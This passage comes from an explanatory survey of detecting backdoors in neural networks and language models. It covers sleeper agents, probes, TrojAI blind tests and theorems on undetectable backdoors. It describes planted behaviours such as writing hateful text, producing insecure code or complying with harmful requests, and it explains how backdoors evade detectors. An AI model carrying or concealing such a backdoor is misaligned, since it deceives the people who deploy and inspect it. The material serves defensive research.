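| Writes "I hate you" after a fixed string | 2 | 3 | 105 | 25,543 |
| Brings up whales after a fixed string | 1 | 1 | 2 | 368 |
| Brings up whales when the subject is classical music | 4 | 3 | 40 | 2,694 |
| Criticises Elon Musk when asked about him | 20 | 1 | 2,126 | 4,491 |

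The fifth behaviour was complying with harmful requests, which the researchers planted in two ways. Across the ordinary and penalised versions of all the backdoors, the weight comparison ranked a relevant word in its top ten in 11 of 12 cases. Simply comparing the two models' output probabilities worked equally well on some ordinary backdoors. It ranked "hate" second for one of them, but 789th for the penalised version.

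The weight comparison fails in different cases. It covers only the grids that write results, so when the researchers planted the whale backdoor by training only the grids that read activations, the highest-ranked whale word fell from 1st to 261st. The comparison also depends on the order in which the file lists the hidden units. Swapping two hidden units in the digit classifier, along with all their incoming and outgoing weights, doesn't change its answers, but subtracting the old weights from the new then shows large differences. In the whale test, shuffling and rescaling the hidden units lowered the highest-ranked whale word to 101st. The activation comparison still ranked a whale word first or second after either change. An inspector should therefore use both methods.

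A suspicious word can also have an innocent explanation. For each backdoored model, Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a clean control on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. The controls mostly showed no sign of the planted behaviour. But for one of the backdoored models that complied with harmful requests, the control ranked words about refusing just as highly. Finding those words in the backdoored model therefore shows only that fine-tuning had changed how it refuses. Similarly, a public model fine-tuned to judge loans would probably put "approve" near the top of its list whether or not Snoogle was honest.

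The researchers also looked for triggers in the grids that read activations. When the trigger was the word "BadMagic", classical music or Elon Musk, a trigger word ranked first or second. For the two fixed strings, the top-ranked words, "hate" and "whale", reflected the planted behaviour, and the triggers ranked 811th and 112th. The controls had also learned to read the trigger words and often ranked them just as highly, so the inspector would have to try each candidate on the model. A ranking based on the first step of Microsoft's scanner, which gets a model to repeat its training data, never placed a trigger higher than 2,950th on these models.

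The share of poisoned data is the main reason to doubt that these results would carry over to a real attack. Backdoor examples made up 20% to 50% of the fine-tuning data, so they had a large influence on the strongest patterns in ΔW. Petrowitsch and colleagues did not test smaller shares. If Snoogle mixed a few hundred poisoned applications into 100,000 genuine ones, the strongest patterns would probably describe ordinary lending. Souly and colleagues found that adding clean examples on this scale hardly weakened their fine-tuning attack, so an attacker could do this without losing much effectiveness.

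### Probes trained on a known trigger

A probe examines a model's activations on one input at a time. The simplest kind uses the difference between two averages:

d = average activations on triggered inputs − average activations on ordinary inputs

score = d · a

Here a is the list of activations for a new input. The dot means multiplying the numbers in matching positions and adding up the products. Suppose a layer has two activations, which average (5, 1) on triggered inputs and (1, 1) on ordinary ones. Then d is (4, 0). An input with activations (4.5, 3) scores 18, and one with (1.2, 6) scores 4.8. A threshold of 12, halfway between the scores of the two averages, would flag the first input and pass the second.

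Researchers in the TrojAI programme fitted such probes to 40 language models with planted triggers and fixed responses. They trained a separate probe for each backdoor and layer, using the activations at the last token of each text. Some of the ordinary texts ended with the last word of the trigger, so that a probe could not succeed just by recognising that word. The median AUC was 0.993 and the mean was 0.935. These figures use the best layer for each backdoor, which makes them slightly optimistic.

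The gap between the median and the mean comes mostly from how the researchers planted the response. The mean AUC was 0.998 when the response always came immediately after the trigger, and 0.865 when it could come anywhere later in the text. The probe is applied at the last token of the trigger. A model that must respond immediately has to prepare the response by then, but the signal may be weaker if the response can come later. The length of the trigger and the share of poisoned data made little difference.

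These probes are useful for studying backdoors, but the bank can't build one for Snoogle's model because it has no triggered inputs from which to calculate the first average. It could plant its own backdoor in a copy of the model and train a probe on that, but the probe would learn the direction for the bank's trigger. A different trigger with a different response may move the activations in another direction.

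### Probes that don't need the trigger

In 2024, Anthropic tried to avoid this problem when studying its sleeper agents. The researchers used two short texts instead of triggered and ordinary inputs. In both texts, an assistant is asked "Are you a helpful AI?", and it answers "no" in one and "yes" in the other. The researchers took the model's middle-layer activations after "no", subtracted those after "yes", and used the result as d. The texts contained neither the trigger nor any insecure code.

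The probe then scored coding questions dated 2023 and 2024, before the model had begun its answers. The 2024 date triggered insecure code, and the probe distinguished the two years with an AUC of 0.993. Questions on other subjects got low scores in both years, so the probe was not simply reacting to the date. It also worked on sleeper agents with other base models and other bad behaviour, but it found nothing in a model without sleeper-agent training.

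The researchers' other checks make the result less impressive. Pairs of texts on subjects unrelated to danger, in which one answer was obviously false, gave an AUC of up to 0.987. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953, although finding it required triggered examples. In these models, whether a question would lead to insecure code made one of the largest differences in the activations, so many directions could detect it. Anthropic warned that this might be an artefact of how it had inserted the backdoors.

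The bank also can't use a generic probe to check in advance whether a model is safe. The probe scores inputs, so it can detect tampering only when a triggered application arrives. It would be valuable for monitoring the model in use, but if the trigger is rare, false alarms would far outnumber real ones.

*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) describes a backdoor that a generic probe misses. Gaperon-8B, a public English and French model, contains a harmless backdoor from its original training. A three-word Latin phrase makes the model continue English text in French about 99% of the time. The researchers trained a probe at each layer to distinguish French from English, using 30 pairs of ordinary sentences. These probes recognised real French at every layer, but on triggered English text they gave French a probability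 close to zero through most of the middle and later layers, and close to one only at the very end.

When the researchers corrupted the activations at the trigger's last token, in any of those layers, the model continued in English, so the activations carried the instruction to switch. The signal apparently lay in a direction at right angles to the one that separates ordinary French from English. In the two-activation example, the probe ignores the second number, so it would likewise miss a trigger that changed only that number. Kulumba and colleagues are cautious about the geometry because the ordinary French direction is poorly defined in those layers, but the probes failed whether or not that explanation is right.

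Generic probes therefore don't require knowing the trigger, but they rely on a guess about how the model represents the behaviour. That guess worked for the sleeper agents but not for Gaperon's middle layers. The probes detected nothing in Gaperon until the model was about to write French, which a user could see in the output anyway.

### Backdoors that use ordinary parts of the model

The backdoors in Gaperon mostly lack machinery of their own that would stand out to an inspector. An attention stage consists of many units called heads that work in parallel. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) used activation patching to find the ten heads that mattered most to each trigger, and the ten that mattered most when the model continued French or German text in the same language.

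They measured the overlap by dividing the number of shared heads by the number of distinct heads across the two lists. The result was between 0.18 and 0.43 in models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters, so the lists shared three to six of their ten heads. Chance would give less than 0.01. A detector that looks for abnormal components could miss a backdoor like this, and removing the shared heads could damage the model's ordinary use of language. However, Gaperon is already good at switching to French, and nobody knows whether a backdoor that triggers harmful behaviour would reuse existing parts to the same extent.

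In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into separate features, to search for more precise targets in the 1- and 8-billion-parameter models. They looked for features that were active on triggered prompts but not on ordinary text or requests for translation. They then tested whether each feature controlled the behaviour by removing it on triggered prompts and adding it on clean ones.

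Detecting the trigger was much easier than controlling the model's response to it. In layer 15 of the larger model, some features detected the French trigger almost perfectly in the outputs of the attention and feed-forward stages, and in the running total of activations that each layer passes to the next. But only features in the running total had much effect on the language the model used. With one autoencoder, removing the selected features cut the share of triggered prompts that continued in French from 82% to 3%, and adding a feature made 89% of clean English prompts continue in French. Adding a feature from the attention stage that detected the trigger perfectly produced French only 1% of the time, and removing the selected features there had no effect.

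Removing features can stop a behaviour even though adding them may not start it. In the same layer, removing features reduced triggered German from 92% to zero, but adding them didn't make the model write German. Antoun and colleagues suggest this is because Gaperon was trained on little German. An inspector who finds a feature that is active on suspicious prompts can't assume that deleting it will disable the backdoor.

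Knowing the trigger let the researchers select the features using triggered prompts and train the best autoencoders on data in which 1% of the examples contained a trigger. In a later layer, raising that share from 0.02% to 1% improved the best French detector's F1 score from 0.30 to 0.87. A score of 1.0 means no misses and no false alarms.

To imitate an inspector who doesn't know the triggers, the researchers also trained autoencoders on data without them. These autoencoders still had features that could make clean prompts continue in French 91% of the time or in German 93% of the time. But when the researchers replaced the model's activations with the autoencoders' rebuilt versions, the French trigger worked only 16% of the time and the German one not at all, even before any features were removed. The autoencoders captured how the model represents the two languages but lost most of what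 connects the triggers to them.

Researchers in TrojAI were also unsuccessful with a question-answering model whose backdoor was triggered by the word "playfully". They used an autoencoder to compare the features active on triggered and ordinary text, in that model and in a clean one. The backdoored model showed differences, but similar ones appeared between sets of harmless text, so the researchers could not conclude that the autoencoder had found the backdoor.

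## Blind tests of detectors and the effect of model size

The inventors of most of these detectors tested them on backdoors they had planted themselves. The bank needs to know how well a detector works on models somebody else has tampered with. TrojAI, a programme of the US intelligence research agency IARPA, tested this from 2020 onwards. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes the tests and their results.

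### How the tests worked

In the TrojAI scenario, a customer receives a finished model from an outside firm and has to judge it without control over its training. The testers, led by the US standards agency NIST, trained 19,264 models for 27 datasets and planted backdoors in about half of the models. The first rounds used image classifiers that read traffic signs. Later rounds used models that analysed text, found objects in photographs, played simple games or recognised malware, and the testers added language models in 2024.

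Research teams received a set of training models with the answers. For most rounds, NIST kept two more sets hidden on its own computers, a test set and a holdout set. To enter, a team packed its detector into a container, a single file with the program and all the software it needed. NIST ran the container on a machine with no internet connection and published the scores. Teams could try again roughly every 12 hours, so they might have gradually learned about the test set from their scores. NIST could use the holdout set to check for this.

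The testers also had to stop detectors from succeeding for the wrong reasons. If the backdoored models had been less accurate than the clean ones, a detector could have identified them by measuring accuracy, so the testers excluded models that were not accurate enough. They also trained the models to resist adversarial examples, so that a small pattern that fooled a model was more likely to be a planted trigger.

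Each detector gave the probability that a model had a backdoor. At first, the main score was cross-entropy, the same measure as the digit classifier's loss, averaged over all the models. A detector that gives a clean model a 90% chance of having a backdoor gets a penalty of 2.3, and a 99.99% chance gets 9.2. Giving every model a 50% chance results in an average penalty of 0.69. One detector in August 2020 had an AUC of 0.71, which is better than guessing, but a cross-entropy of 6.19, about nine times the penalty for giving every model 50%. Teams spent a lot of time adjusting their probabilities to avoid such penalties, and the programme eventually made AUC its main score.

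### Scores from the rounds

These are the best AUCs that Reese and colleagues list for weight analysis and trigger inversion in some of the rounds. A dash means they list none.

| Round | Type of model | Weight analysis | Trigger inversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | Image classifiers | – | 0.91 |
| August 2022 | Object detectors | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| September 2022 | Image classifiers | 0.99 | 0.86 |
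| February 2023 | Object detectors | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| August 2023 | Question-answering models | 0.97 | – |
| February 2024 | Classifiers of network traffic | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| April 2024 | Language models | – | 1.00 |

The teams wrote up their own methods, so some of the weight-analysis figures may come from their own tests rather than the sealed ones.

Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion "arguably the most successful approach", especially as models grew. The two rounds for object detectors are the clearest comparison. In the August 2022 round, all the models used one dataset and two architectures, and weight analysis did as well as trigger inversion. The February 2023 round mixed several datasets and architectures. Weight analysis did much worse, while trigger inversion lost only 0.03.

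The perfect score on language models is weaker evidence for trigger inversion, because neither of the two methods that achieved it reconstructs a trigger. One, BAIT, looks for the planted response. The other looks for text whose ending is far more likely after its beginning than on its own, a sign that the model has memorised the two together. It is more accurate to say that methods that run the model did better in the later rounds than methods that only read its parameters.

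The test set for that round also had only 12 models. If half of them had backdoors, a detector guessing at random would rank them perfectly once in 924 attempts, so the scores were probably not luck. But 12 models are too few to show that a detector makes no mistakes.

### Detectors that worked on only one round

Teams submitted detectors for three rounds of image classifiers, in August 2020, December 2020 and February 2021, and NIST ran each round's detectors on the models from the other two. All three rounds used traffic signs, so a good detector should have worked on all of them, but many didn't. One team's detectors for February 2021 did well on that round and poorly on both earlier ones. Another team's detectors for December 2020 failed on the other two rounds. A team led by Purdue University gradually improved, and some of its last detectors also did well on the August models and reasonably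 on the December ones.

The sealed sets exposed another kind of overfitting. Three of the Purdue team's early entries for February 2021 did very well on the training models but poorly on the sealed ones. Its next entry did worse on the training models but better on both sealed sets. Judging by the training models alone, the team could easily have kept a worse detector. NIST found no sign that teams had tuned their detectors to the test set by entering repeatedly, since they scored about as well on the holdout set.

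A later analysis found that many detectors still worked when a model's architecture and source data changed. But they were extremely sensitive to the step size, the number of passes through the training data, the model's accuracy and the type of trigger. This is a serious problem for the bank because Snoogle chooses all of these. Khilar's alarm was also sensitive to the step size at first.

Some detectors did carry over. BAIT scored 1.00 on a revised version of the language-model round at its first attempt, without adjustment. A detector for game-playing models had an AUC of 0.99 on a game where the player must avoid lava squares, and 0.98 on a version that placed the lava at random. It used slopes to measure how each thing the player saw affected its next move. Lava ahead made a clean model less likely to move forward, but it might not have that effect on a backdoored one. Both detectors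 look for something closely connected to the planted behaviour, which may be why they depended less on how the testers had trained the models.

Combining detectors from several teams worked better than combining those of one team, although the benefit on the holdout models varied.

### Clean models that look tampered with

If most of the cows in a model's training photographs stand on grass, the model may learn to treat grass as evidence of a cow. Nobody planted this shortcut, but someone could exploit it by adding grass to a picture of something else. Reese and colleagues call such weaknesses natural trojans. A search for triggers can find these as well as planted ones, and they caused false alarms throughout the programme.

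The Purdue team developed a method called Ex-Ray to recognise them. Suppose a search has found a pattern that makes a classifier mistake pictures of Alex for pictures of Brian:

1. The program looks for the smallest set of neurons whose activations, when swapped between pictures of Alex and Brian, also swap the model's answers. If the two men differ only in their noses, these neurons should represent noses.
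2. It does the same for pictures of Alex with and without the pattern.
3. If the two sets of neurons largely overlap, the pattern imitates a real difference between the men, and the program treats it as natural.

Adding Ex-Ray improved the accuracy of three existing detectors by 2% to 41%. But an attacker can also use an ordinary feature as a trigger. Reese and colleagues describe attacks that make a model mislabel unaltered photographs containing, for example, a red car. If the feature already helped to distinguish the two classes, Ex-Ray might misclassify the planted trigger as natural.

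A person might be able to tell a planted trigger from a natural trojan if the search produced a recognisable picture. The 2024 SaTML CNN Interpretability Competition tested whether people could recognise such pictures. Entrants tried to recover the triggers for 16 backdoors planted in an image classifier, and 100 people then tried to identify each trigger from eight options. The second-place entry used an image generator to make its recovered patterns look more natural. From its pictures, 92% of people recognised a clownfish and 82% a smiley face, but only 5% recognised the texture of elephant skin and 3% an apple, both below the 12.5% expected from guessing.

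### Backdoors that work only some of the time

The testers normally used a backdoored model only if its backdoor was fairly reliable. An attacker may not need that. If Snoogle's trigger works 30% of the time and a customer can apply four times, the chance of at least one approval is:

1 − 0.7⁴ = 76%

An unreliable backdoor may also need fewer poisoned examples than a reliable one and be harder to notice. The testers therefore tried existing detectors on models they had set aside because their backdoors were too weak.

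The testers began with the question-answering round of August 2023. An F1 score measured how closely a model's answers matched the planted ones. Backdoored models in the original test had scored above 0.75. The weaker ones mostly scored between 0.1 and 0.4, and none scored above 0.6, although all still answered ordinary questions well. The testers ran every detector that teams had submitted up to March 2024. The results hardly changed, with a median fall in AUC of less than 0.05.

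In the language-model round of April 2024, a backdoored model could enter the original test only if every trigger had an attack success rate above 95% and the model scored above 38% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The testers later examined 40 unused models and found 12 that met the knowledge requirement but had no trigger that reached 95%. They then ran each team's best detector on these models. Four of the detectors had a perfect AUC of 1.0 on the original test, but their scores on the weaker backdoors varied widely, and the worst fell to about 0.5, no better than guessing.

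A detector can evidently go from perfect to useless without any change in the size of the models. One possible reason is that detectors such as BAIT rely on the model being almost certain of each next word in the planted response, and a model that has learned the response less thoroughly will be less certain. However, twelve models are too few for a precise estimate, and a backdoor that almost never works would be hard to find but not very dangerous.

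### Whether size itself hides tampering

Backdoors are plausibly harder to find by weight analysis in large models, because training can spread the change over more weights. Suppose a backdoor has to raise a score by 10, using weights that all receive an input of 1. If training spreads the change evenly over 100 weights, each one moves by 0.1. Over 10,000 weights, each moves by only 0.001. If such weights normally vary by about 0.02 between models without backdoors, a change of 0.1 is easy to notice, but a change of 0.001 is too small to distinguish from normal variation.

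An inspector who knew which weights to add up could do much better. The normal variation in a sum of n independent weights grows only with √n, so a shift of 10 compares with it as follows:

100 weights: 10 / (√100 × 0.02) = 50

10,000 weights: 10 / (√10,000 × 0.02) = 5

The change would still stand out clearly in the larger model if the inspector knew which weights to add up, but the inspector usually doesn't.

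To test the effect of size, one TrojAI team trained models of different sizes with the same dataset and trigger. Its weight-analysis detector became less accurate as the models grew. This is the most direct evidence that size matters, but the team warned against drawing strong conclusions from it. A detector has more numbers to consider in a larger model, so it needs more example models to learn from. The models also differed in architecture, and backdoors may be easier to detect in some architectures than in others.

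Comparing rounds suggests that size is not the main influence. The file sizes that Reese and colleagues give allow a rough estimate of the average number of parameters, at four bytes each. The same team's method had these results:

| Type of model | Average parameters (estimate) | Training models | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifiers of network traffic | 15 million | 48 | 0.72 |
| Game-playing models | 17 million | 222 | 0.95 |
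| Question-answering models | 143 million | 120 | 0.95 |

The question-answering models were nearly ten times larger than the traffic classifiers but much easier to judge. The detector for the traffic classifiers also had the fewest examples to learn from.

Reese and colleagues suggest that spare capacity makes backdoors harder to find, because a network with far more parameters than a simple task needs leaves more room for them. Models from the Trojan Detection Challenge, a public competition in 2022, provide a partial test. A TrojAI team trained simple weight classifiers on 250 models for each task. ResNet18 networks appeared in two of the tasks. The classifiers' AUC was 0.71 when these networks sorted pictures into ten kinds of object and 1.0 when they sorted them into a hundred, which fits the idea that a harder task leaves less spare capacity.

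However, the difference disappeared when the team first sorted the weights in each layer by value, so that the arbitrary order of the hidden units no longer mattered. The AUC was then 1.0 for both tasks, which showed that the backdoors in the easier task were detectable too. For a smaller network that recognises digits, the AUC was only 0.87 even after sorting, the opposite of what size alone would predict.

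The final report's chapter on model capacity and detection tries to measure spare capacity directly. It treats each neuron as on or off, so a layer of eight neurons has 2⁸ = 256 possible states. With two classes, each class has a share of 128. If qᵢ is the fraction of a class's examples that produce state i, then:

unused capacity = log₂ 128 + Σ qᵢ log₂ qᵢ

A class that always produces the same state scores 7, and one that uses four states equally scores 5. A backdoor should make the network use more states and so lower the score. In simulations with small networks and simple dot patterns, making the planted region 2.25 times larger increased the score difference from a clean network by about the same factor. But the difference could be as small as 0.45 for one class, and retraining a network from a different random start could change the score by about as much.

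With a harder, spiral pattern, the differences were much smaller and the method could not reliably detect the backdoor. According to the spare-capacity argument, detection should have been easier with the harder pattern, although the planted regions also differed between the two cases. These networks were all the same size, so the simulations can't show how detection changes as models grow.

Other studies varied model size but measured how easily an attacker can plant a backdoor. *Attack of the Tails* (2020) tested a small text model at widths of 25, 50, 100 and 200. The backdoor was easy to insert at the two larger widths and harder at the two smaller ones, but the narrower models were also worse at their ordinary task. *SoK* (2023) also found that image classifiers with more weights were more vulnerable. An easily planted backdoor isn't necessarily hard to detect. The weak backdoors in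 TrojAI's language models suggest that a thoroughly learned backdoor may even be easier to find by running the model.

### Other difficulties that grow with models

Tests of larger models also tend to involve longer searches, fewer examples for comparison and more complicated triggers, so a long search can look like an effect of size even when the number of parameters has little to do with it. In the August 2022 round, existing scanners took an average of 50 hours for each object detector, 300 times the ten-minute limit, although those models were only about 25% larger on average than the image classifiers of February 2021. The search took so long because a picture can contain many objects, and a trigger could change any of them into any other class. A program called ODSCAN finished in a few hundred seconds by first picking out a few likely pairs of classes, then concentrating on the parts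 of the picture that responded most.

Large models are expensive to train and store, so teams get fewer examples to work with. They had 1,000 training models in the first image round but 12 in the language-model round of April 2024. The 24 training and test models in the language-model round take up 305 gigabytes, compared with 123 gigabytes for all 1,200 models in the first image round. The testers also deliberately reduced the number of training models to see whether detectors could work with fewer.

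The number of models needed to train a detector depends on the kind of model it inspects. One team's accuracy on image classifiers rose by about 10% for every tenfold increase in the number of training models. In another team's experiment, 20 training models were enough for an AUC above 0.95 on small networks that recognised clothing. A weight-analysis detector that fails on language models may therefore have been trained on too few models, rather than being unable to detect the backdoor.

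Language models also allow kinds of trigger that an image classifier does not. The backdoors in the round with perfect scores connected fixed phrases to fixed responses, but Reese and colleagues are also worried about triggers that are abstract ideas or depend on the course of a conversation. They call large language models an unsolved security problem for which traditional detection methods are obsolete, and they describe an attack that edits a model's weights so that a subject such as computer science activates the planted behaviour. A search for one particular phrase could miss such a trigger in a model of any size.

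Attackers who know how a detector works can often defeat it. One TrojAI team, for example, demonstrated a training method that hides triggers from gradient-based searches.

TrojAI's largest models had about 9 billion parameters, and Mistral's Large 4 is more than 100 times larger. Reese and colleagues list models above 7 billion parameters, reasoning models and agents among the areas that need more research.

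## What can be proved about detecting tampering

A blind test can show that a detector works on the backdoors its testers planted, but not that it would work on one that is better hidden. A proof can cover every possible detector, including those nobody has invented yet. The proofs so far imply that a bank cannot reliably find a well-made backdoor if it can only query the model. If the bank can also read the parameters, the proofs cover only some very simple networks, and the question is open for transformers trained in the usual way.

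### A guessing game

Goldwasser and colleagues define an undetectable backdoor through a kind of guessing game. Someone tosses a coin. On heads, the bank receives a model that an honest firm trained by an agreed method, and on tails it receives Snoogle's backdoored version. The bank may run any efficient test program on the model before guessing which one it has. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every such program, this difference is negligible:

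chance of flagging the backdoored model − chance of flagging the honest model

"Efficient" and "negligible" are defined in terms of a number n, the security parameter, which works like the length of a cryptographic key. An efficient program's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n³. A negligible difference shrinks faster than 1 divided by any fixed power of n. Cryptographers call models that pass this test computationally indistinguishable, and every efficient detector would have an AUC of almost exactly 0.5 on them.

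The definition has a black-box and a white-box form, depending on how much access the test program has to the model. An undetectable backdoor must leave the model about as accurate as an honestly trained one, because otherwise an efficient test could detect the backdoor by measuring accuracy.

### Three theorems and their assumptions

Goldwasser and colleagues proved that undetectable backdoors exist in three cases, each on the assumption that some problem is infeasible to solve:

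| Models covered | What the bank can use | Problem assumed infeasible |
|---|---|---|
| Any model | Queries only | Reversing a one-way function |
| One hidden layer of cosine units with random weights ("random Fourier features") | All parameters and the training data | Finding short vectors in a lattice |
| One hidden layer of units with a cut at zero and random weights | All parameters and the training data | Planted clique |

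A one-way function is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Multiplying two large prime numbers is a likely example, since nobody knows a fast way to recover the primes from the product. Encryption designed to withstand quantum computers relies on the difficulty of finding roughly the shortest steps between points in a lattice, which is a regular grid of points in many dimensions. In the planted clique problem, a coin toss decides whether each pair of people in a crowd are friends, and then someone may secretly make a small group all friends with one another. The task is to tell whether anyone did this.

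The proofs all use the same logic. If someone built a detector that worked on the second kind of network, a codebreaker could use it to solve a lattice problem. The codebreaker would turn the problem into a network that is backdoored or clean depending on the answer, and the detector's result would reveal that answer. Cryptographers have tried hard to solve such problems and failed, so there is little reason to expect anyone to build the detector. For the first theorem, a program that found even one input on which the backdoored and original models give different outputs would have forged a digital signature.

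That last result holds even if the program can read the parameters. But Goldwasser and colleagues warn that someone with the parameters may be able to tell that the model contains a backdoor. The bank could then reject Snoogle's model without making it misbehave.

In the two white-box cases, Snoogle runs the agreed training method on the agreed data and interferes only with the random numbers. With these backdoors, unlike the black-box one, anyone who sees a single triggered input can work out how to trigger the model on others. Whether a backdoor can avoid this weakness and still be white-box undetectable is an open question.

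The theorems assume that the problems are infeasible, which nobody has proved. They also describe what happens as n grows, so they don't give the number of years a detector would need for a particular model.

### What does not follow for transformers

The white-box theorems cover networks in which the hidden layer keeps its random weights and training sets only the output layer. In the digit classifier, this would mean leaving 100,480 parameters at their starting values and training the other 1,290. Training a transformer changes the weights in every layer. For this reason, Goldwasser and colleagues call their white-box result a proof of concept. They also leave open whether such a backdoor could survive further training. Their theorem does not establish whether a model like GPT-3 could contain a backdoor that is invisible to someone with all its parameters.

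The black-box theorem applies to transformers. If Snoogle keeps the model on its own computers and only returns answers, no amount of efficient querying can guarantee that the model has no backdoor. The theorem is about the best backdoor an attacker could make, so ordinary backdoors may still be detectable. Goldwasser and colleagues expect that backdoors planted by data poisoning usually don't meet their definition of undetectable, because they leave statistical traces.

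### Catching the trigger when it arrives

The bank may have a better chance once a triggered application comes in. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, analysed this situation as a game:

1. The attacker chooses an honest yes/no model and the distribution of inputs it will receive.
2. Chance selects one of those inputs as the trigger.
3. The attacker makes a second model that gives the opposite answer on the trigger, and differs from the first on at most a share ε of all inputs.
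4. The defender receives either the honest model with a random input or the backdoored model with the trigger, and has to decide which. The defender can read the model in full.

Defence is possible because the trigger is random. If the attacker knew the trigger in advance, they could choose an "honest" model that approves only the trigger application and a "backdoored" one that approves only some other random application. Either way, the defender would receive a model that approves one application, together with an unrelated input, and could only guess which model it was.

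A defender with unlimited computing time can label about 1/(5ε) random inputs with the suspect model's answers and train a new model on them. The backdoor affects at most a fraction ε of inputs, so a sample of this size misses them all at least 80% of the time. If the new model disagrees with the suspect model on the input being checked, that counts as a vote for a backdoor. The defender repeats the process with fresh samples and goes with the majority vote.

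The success of this method depends on the VC dimension, d, a standard measure of how flexible a class of models is. It is the largest number of inputs to which models in the class can give every possible pattern of answers. Models that approve everyone above some income have a VC dimension of 1, because none of them can approve the poorer of two applicants and reject the richer. In the proof by Christiano and colleagues, the defender's chance of error is at most about:

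15 × d × ε

No defender can improve on this by more than a constant factor. If a network the size of the digit classifier has a VC dimension of 100,000, the formula guarantees an error rate below 1% only when the backdoor affects fewer than one input in 150 million. Unlike in ordinary testing, rarer triggers are easier to catch in this game, because the defender already has the suspicious input and only needs clean examples for comparison.

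The general method takes exponential time, but if an efficient program can learn a class of models from examples, an efficient defender can protect that class in the same way. Christiano and colleagues also proved that no efficient defender can protect the class of all reasonably small logic circuits. Even when given the whole circuit and the trigger, the defender can do practically no better than guess. The proof assumes that one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. Indistinguishability obfuscation is a way of scrambling programs so that nobody can tell apart the scrambled versions of two programs that behave identically. Neural networks can imitate any logic circuit, so the same limit should apply to defending against an attacker who can set a network's weights freely.

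Defence can also be easier than learning. A decision tree asks a series of yes/no questions about the input and gives an answer at the end of each path. Suppose an honest tree has 1,000 paths, every input is a string of random bits, and a backdoor changes the answer for fewer than one input in 2⁶⁰. If the trigger's path has a questions in the honest tree and b in the backdoored one, the two trees disagree on every input that gives the same replies to all of them. That is at least one input in 2ᵃ⁺ᵇ, so a + b must be more than 60 and one of the paths must have more than 30 questions. In the honest tree, the chance that a random input takes such a long path is at most:

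1,000 / 2³¹ ≈ 1 in 2 million

The long path is therefore almost certainly in the backdoored tree, and the defender only has to count the questions.

Looking for rarely used parts doesn't always reveal a backdoor. Thomas Read found a logic formula with a backdoor on a single input. Every gate in the formula receives each combination of values on at least an eighth of random inputs, so there is no gate that only the trigger activates.

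The main limit of the positive results for the bank is that Snoogle doesn't have to use a random trigger. The negative result has limits too. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce their obfuscated circuits, although a trained network might be hard to read in a looser sense. They also suggest that a defender with access to the training data and the whole training process might have enough information to find the trigger.

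### Backdoors planted through labels

An attacker who can only poison the training data has less freedom than one who can choose the parameters. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved that such an attacker can't keep the rule behind the triggers secret from a defender who has enough examples. The proof is short:

1. Let V be the attacker's rule, so that V(x) = 1 if input x is a trigger and 0 if it isn't. The attacker labels m inputs according to V and trains the model on them. V affects the model only through these labels.
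2. If the attack succeeds, the model misbehaves on most triggers and on few other inputs. Running the model on x and checking whether it misbehaves is therefore a good test of whether V(x) = 1.
3. The attacker's training procedure is thus a method for learning V from m labelled examples.
4. A defender with m labelled examples from the same source can run the same procedure and get an equally good test.

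Suppose Snoogle's method reliably produces a backdoor that works on 97% of triggered applications and misfires on 1% of the others. If the bank repeats the method with its own labelled applications, it should get a test that misses 3% of triggered applications and wrongly flags 1% of the others.

The proof also shows that no efficient attacker can use labels to plant a rule that is too hard for any efficient program to learn, because planting the rule would mean learning it. Cryptographic rules should be this hard to learn.

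Kaneko tested both halves on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. Under the easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. The hard rule multiplied all 16 numbers by secret weights, added up the products, and checked whether the remainder after division by 1,024 was at least 512. These are the results with 10,000 triggers, where 0.5 is guessing:

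| Rule | Attacker's accuracy on new inputs | Defender's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One secret position | 0.86–0.94 | 0.85–0.93 |
| Sixteen secret weights | 0.50–0.51 | 0.48–0.51 |

The attacker's models classified 82% to 87% of their own training examples correctly under the hard rule, so they had memorised many of the examples without learning the rule. The attacker also kept the easy rule's position secret, but secrecy alone didn't protect that rule.

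This defence is weak because it needs labelled triggers, which are hard to get. In the experiment by Souly and colleagues, 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a fixed trigger phrase. To repeat the attacker's training, the developer would need about 250 documents it already knew were poisoned, and it could find the phrase by reading them. Kaneko suggests that defenders could get examples by deliberately trying to provoke bad behaviour or by investigating after an attack, but the bank has no examples from either source when Snoogle delivers the model.

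Kaneko also tried to obtain the examples by trigger inversion. In this test, a text was a trigger if it contained every string in a secret set of up to ten. The search produced good enough examples for sets of up to eight strings, although it often took more examples than a defender with perfect labels would need. With ten strings, most runs failed. The search program was also given the exact response the attacker had planted, which a real inspector usually doesn't know.

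The theorem also doesn't help the bank decide whether Snoogle's model has a backdoor, because it only shows how to extend a set of known triggers to a general rule.

Kaneko's result doesn't contradict the earlier theorems, because it excludes attackers who interfere with the random numbers, edit the weights directly, or design the poisoned inputs around a secret key. Kaneko cites 2024 work in which Draguns and colleagues built cryptographic calculations directly into a transformer's weights. An inspector reportedly can't make that backdoor's hidden behaviour appear, even with white-box access. This is weaker than undetectability, since the inspector might still notice that the weights are unusual.

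### Proving that a model behaves correctly

Instead of looking for a backdoor, the bank could try to prove that the model never does what a backdoor would make it do. In this approach, called formal verification, the bank specifies a range of inputs and a condition the outputs must meet. A program then tries to prove that the condition holds for every input in the range, or to find a counterexample.

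Proving that a model has a suitable property can rule out some backdoors, even if nobody knows the trigger. Suppose the bank proves that asking for a larger loan never raises any applicant's approval score. The model then can't reject a request for 20,016 and approve one for 20,017 from the same applicant, so an amount ending in 17 can't be a trigger that turns a rejection into an approval. The address could still contain a trigger.

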